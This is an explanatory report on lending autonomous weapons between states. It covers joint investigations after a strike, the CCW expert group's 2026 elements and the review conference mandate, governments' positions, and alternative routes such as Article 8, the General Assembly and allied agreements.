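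Logs, however, can show that the video was on the major's screen but not that the major was looking at it. A classification score may not explain why the robot confused the vehicles. Investigators would still need witnesses, and engineers would have to run the same software version on the recorded images to see whether it repeated the mistake.

### Agreeing on an investigation in advance

After the strike, A would want to protect its software, B its officer and the company its contract. The loan agreement should therefore settle who leads an investigation, how soon it starts and what each side must hand over. If B's investigators cannot question A's crew, they may learn what the major ordered but not what the crew told the major. A small group of cleared experts from both states could examine the software without publishing it.

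The agreement should also keep investigations into faults separate from prosecutions. The US Air Force gives witnesses some protection in its safety investigations and runs other inquiries that can support legal action. A similar arrangement could persuade an engineer to admit quickly that the profile was faulty, so that the coalition could stop using the other five robots. It should not shield anyone from prosecution if independent evidence points to a crime.

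Agreements on visiting forces often let the sending state prosecute its soldiers for what they do on duty. A would then handle any case against its crew and B any case against its major, so each court might hear only part of the evidence. The two states could promise to share evidence and witnesses. They could also name an outside body to investigate, such as the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which was set up under Additional Protocol I and carried out its first investigation in 2017. An outside inquiry would be especially useful if the two governments blamed each other.

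The families should not have to wait for that dispute to end. A and B could agree before the loan that either will pay the families early, without admitting liability, and that they will divide the cost later. The agreement would bind only A and B, so the families' government could still bring a claim against both.

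## Negotiations on international rules

A loan agreement binds only the states that sign it. Rules for every lender and borrower would require a treaty or a wider political understanding. Governments have been discussing one for autonomous weapons since 2013, mainly in Geneva. In November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to develop an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The drafts so far mainly cover how states use autonomous weapons and contain little about lending them.

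### How one state can block a decision

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm people indiscriminately. The convention itself mostly sets out procedure, and its protocols contain the bans and limits on specific weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can decline the rest, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that chose to accept it.

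The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. That state also has influence long before the decision, because other delegations will give up a sentence they want in order to save the rest of the text. The benefit of consensus is that the main military powers take part. Japan and South Korea both gave their participation as a reason for staying with the convention, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

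Even the rules for running a meeting need consensus. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening session, Russia accepted them only on condition that non-governmental observers spoke about their specialist subjects and did not accuse member states of anything. Russia said the decision on the rules would be void if they did.

### How the experts reached a text

The member states agreed in 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists delegations' proposals to the group, which ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. In 2023 the member states told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". That wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document.

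The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador. He combined the states' proposals into a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument from that draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The group adopted its final report on the night of 4–5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing a Washington Post investigation, says that American and Russian diplomats had worked on it for about 15 hours in closed session. One of the Post's sources called the editing "death by a thousand small cuts".

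### What the elements contain

The elements follow what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The table compares the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS with the adopted report, as the chair and delegations described it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Use prohibited | Restrictions remain |
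| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No separate prohibition |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Changes that the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Removed |
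| Review after a modification | Required if it significantly affects targeting or effects | Left for later talks |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Removed |

The final report also lacks earlier wording on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the group removed references to design and development. Fakti.bg reports that the text also lost a safeguard that would have required a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

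The new phrase on the human role, "control and human judgement", is a compromise. In March 2026 the United States had refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The new phrase places "human" after "control", probably deliberately. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly, so limits that a commander sets before activation could count as control.

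Türkiye recorded a narrower reading before the adoption. It told the group that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. It also said that "must" in the text reflected only duties each state already had. So a lender and a borrower could both endorse the elements and still disagree about whether a robot may patrol a street for an hour without a link.

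The elements still have some value. The United States and Russia have both accepted a text under which lawful use of these weapons requires control and human judgement, and nobody can pass accountability to a machine. A government that denied either point would now have to explain why it had joined the consensus.

### What the November conference decided

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate.

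Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a weaker mandate. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

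In 2028 the group is supposed to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. It could be anything from a set of guidelines to a binding protocol, which any state can still block. The mandate also leaves the content open, including which weapons to ban and how much human control to require. The Turkish outlet Anews quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed".

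Procedural disputes meanwhile prevented the conference from fulfilling one of its purposes, which was to review how states were applying the convention and its existing protocols.

### Why governments disagree

Opponents of a binding treaty mostly argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applied fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. A state that borrowed weapons could then decide that almost any form was sufficient.

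The United States has similar doubts about new standards but gives more technical reasons. It argues that existing law does not require a fixed level of human control, and that requiring one could needlessly restrict useful weapons. In its view, what counts as sufficient judgement depends on the weapon and the mission. American delegates asked for several more years of work on how the law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. They also proposed that states voluntarily share their practice. The text does have these gaps, but some exist because the group removed clauses that would have begun to fill them.

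Israel has explained its position in less detail. It told the September meeting that the experts' report left open what kind of instrument might follow, and that the convention was the right place to continue the talks.

China's position is less clear. In September it supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, which committed it to very little. In a 2022 working paper it had described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, strikes indiscriminately and evolves by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the description covers few weapons that militaries would want to build, and it excludes a lent robot with a working stop command.

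Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian. Its reasons are less clear, since its own drones are increasingly autonomous. A protocol that banned only weapons nobody could use lawfully might not restrict Ukraine much.

The treaty's supporters want common rules before armies come to depend on these weapons. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law differently. This would be especially awkward in a loan, because the lender and the borrower could apply different interpretations to the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, argued that states were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons and that further open-ended discussion would only let the practice spread.

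The ICRC agrees that the elements are a sufficient basis for negotiations, but considers them too weak to be the outcome. It wants to add its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people and its proposed limit on targets to objects that are military by nature. It fears that anti-personnel versions would endanger soldiers who surrender, that police forces would adopt them, and that armed groups would acquire and modify them. It told the September meeting that the final report mostly restated general principles, when developers and commanders needed specific guidance.

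Singapore made the strongest case for patience. It said that many would see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that one without the states most able to build and use the weapons would hardly be effective. This is a serious objection to a treaty that only non-users join, but a less persuasive reason to keep the present process, which lets those same states veto the text whether or not they intend to join.

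### Why 163 states and 100 states are both right

After the conference, the ICRC urged governments to act on a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That number is not directly comparable with Reuters' figure of around 100 states that wanted binding rules fairly soon.

The 163 states supported a resolution in October 2026 in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. All 193 UN members can vote there, and a vote in favour does not commit a state to anything. The convention has 128 members, so at least 35 of the 163 states had no say in the Geneva talks. A resolution calling for "an instrument" can also attract states that would prefer a non-binding one.

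About 100 states backed binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to an explainer by Anews. The other 60 or so do not necessarily oppose one, because some were absent and others may not have spoken. In early September, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention.

A state's vote on a resolution can reveal little about which later proposals it will support. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel were not among them, but both opposed the seven states' proposal two years later.

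### Which steps of a loan the elements would govern

The table covers a lent robot from testing to investigation. The gaps in the last column are inferred from the December draft and accounts of the final report.

| Step | What the draft or the final elements offer | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and legal review | States review the weapon and learn its limits | Any duty to give the borrower the results |
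| Delivery | The removed clause would have barred transfers of unlawful weapons | A lawful weapon lent to a careless borrower |
| Shared command | The draft requires a responsible chain of command | Which state's chain counts |
| Handover between stations | Nothing specific | Whether the new operator must reassess an active attack |
| Updates during the loan | The draft required a review of significant changes | Who carries it out, now that the clause has gone |
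| Attack | Humanitarian law, with control and human judgement | Whose standard applies if the two states differ |
| Lost link or recall | The draft asks for timely deactivation or self-neutralisation | Which state may stop the robot |
| Investigation | The draft requires each state to investigate incidents | Access to the other state's crew and records |

In den Bosch removed the transfer clause on 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He said that the subject could return in later negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia went further and asked for wording on the risks of transfer and of diversion, in which weapons end up with someone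 other than the intended recipient.

Restoring the clause would do little about loans. It covered only weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, and a lender would always say that its robot could be used lawfully. The greater danger is a robot that a trained crew can use lawfully in open country but an untrained crew cannot use lawfully in a market.

The convention's 1996 protocol on mines offers a better model. It allows members to transfer mines only to a state or an authorised state agency, which excludes armed groups. It also requires both the supplier and the recipient to comply with the protocol. Negotiators could copy these rules almost word for word.

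A protocol meant to cover loans would need a broader definition of transfer than the one in the mines protocol, so that it includes temporary control. The mines protocol defines a transfer as involving both movement across a border and a transfer of "title to and control over" the mines. A borrower gets control of a robot but not title to it, so a lender could argue that a loan is not a transfer. If an ally takes over a robot by remote link for a night, the robot may not cross a border either.

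The elements apply only partly to armed groups. The December draft recognises that humanitarian law binds all parties to a conflict, including in civil wars, but it addresses its practical measures to states. Even a strict instrument would not cover most of the drones that foreign sponsors have supplied in Sudan and Yemen, because those drones are not autonomous weapons.

### Other ways to make rules

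Article 8 of the convention offers a way to start negotiations that no single member can veto. Any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Panama suggested exploring this option in September. The 70 members that supported negotiations would be enough for a majority if all of them were willing to use this route. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so an objector might still be able to veto the final text.

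The General Assembly can decide by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The same could happen with autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) set out routes to negotiations in case the Geneva talks failed. South Africa and India disagree about how quickly to negotiate, but both warned against splitting the work between forums.

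A group of willing states could also write a treaty on their own, as supporters of a mine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it helped to make anti-personnel mines much less acceptable. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they wanted mines available against a Russian attack. These governments might also want autonomous weapons for that reason.

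A treaty of this kind would complicate loans between a member and a non-member. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions addresses a similar problem by letting its members fight alongside states that use these munitions, but a member may not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. Under an equivalent rule for robots, a battalion commander from a member state could work beside an American crew but could not order it to switch on a prohibited mode. The commander would need to know before the battle which modes were prohibited.

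Political declarations are quicker, and states can join them without changing their laws. In 2026 more than 80 delegations attended an international conference on military AI, which produced voluntary "Pathways to Action", according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. A declaration could ask lenders to disclose known faults and borrowers to report errors. Responsible states might comply, and other states could question those that did not. But a lender that was embarrassed by a fault, or was secretly arming a militia, would face few consequences for ignoring the declaration.

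Agreements between allies are the most practical way to deal with handover and shared command. NATO members already use common command terms and message formats, so they could add a rule that a new operator must cancel any pending attack, or that a lender must warn of known errors before each mission. They could do this without waiting for Russia's consent in Geneva. Such an agreement would not restrain Russia, the sponsors of armed groups or allies that did not join, and it might be kept secret from the people living where the robots operate. Allies could publish the parts that protect civilians and offer them to the expert group when it meets in 2027.
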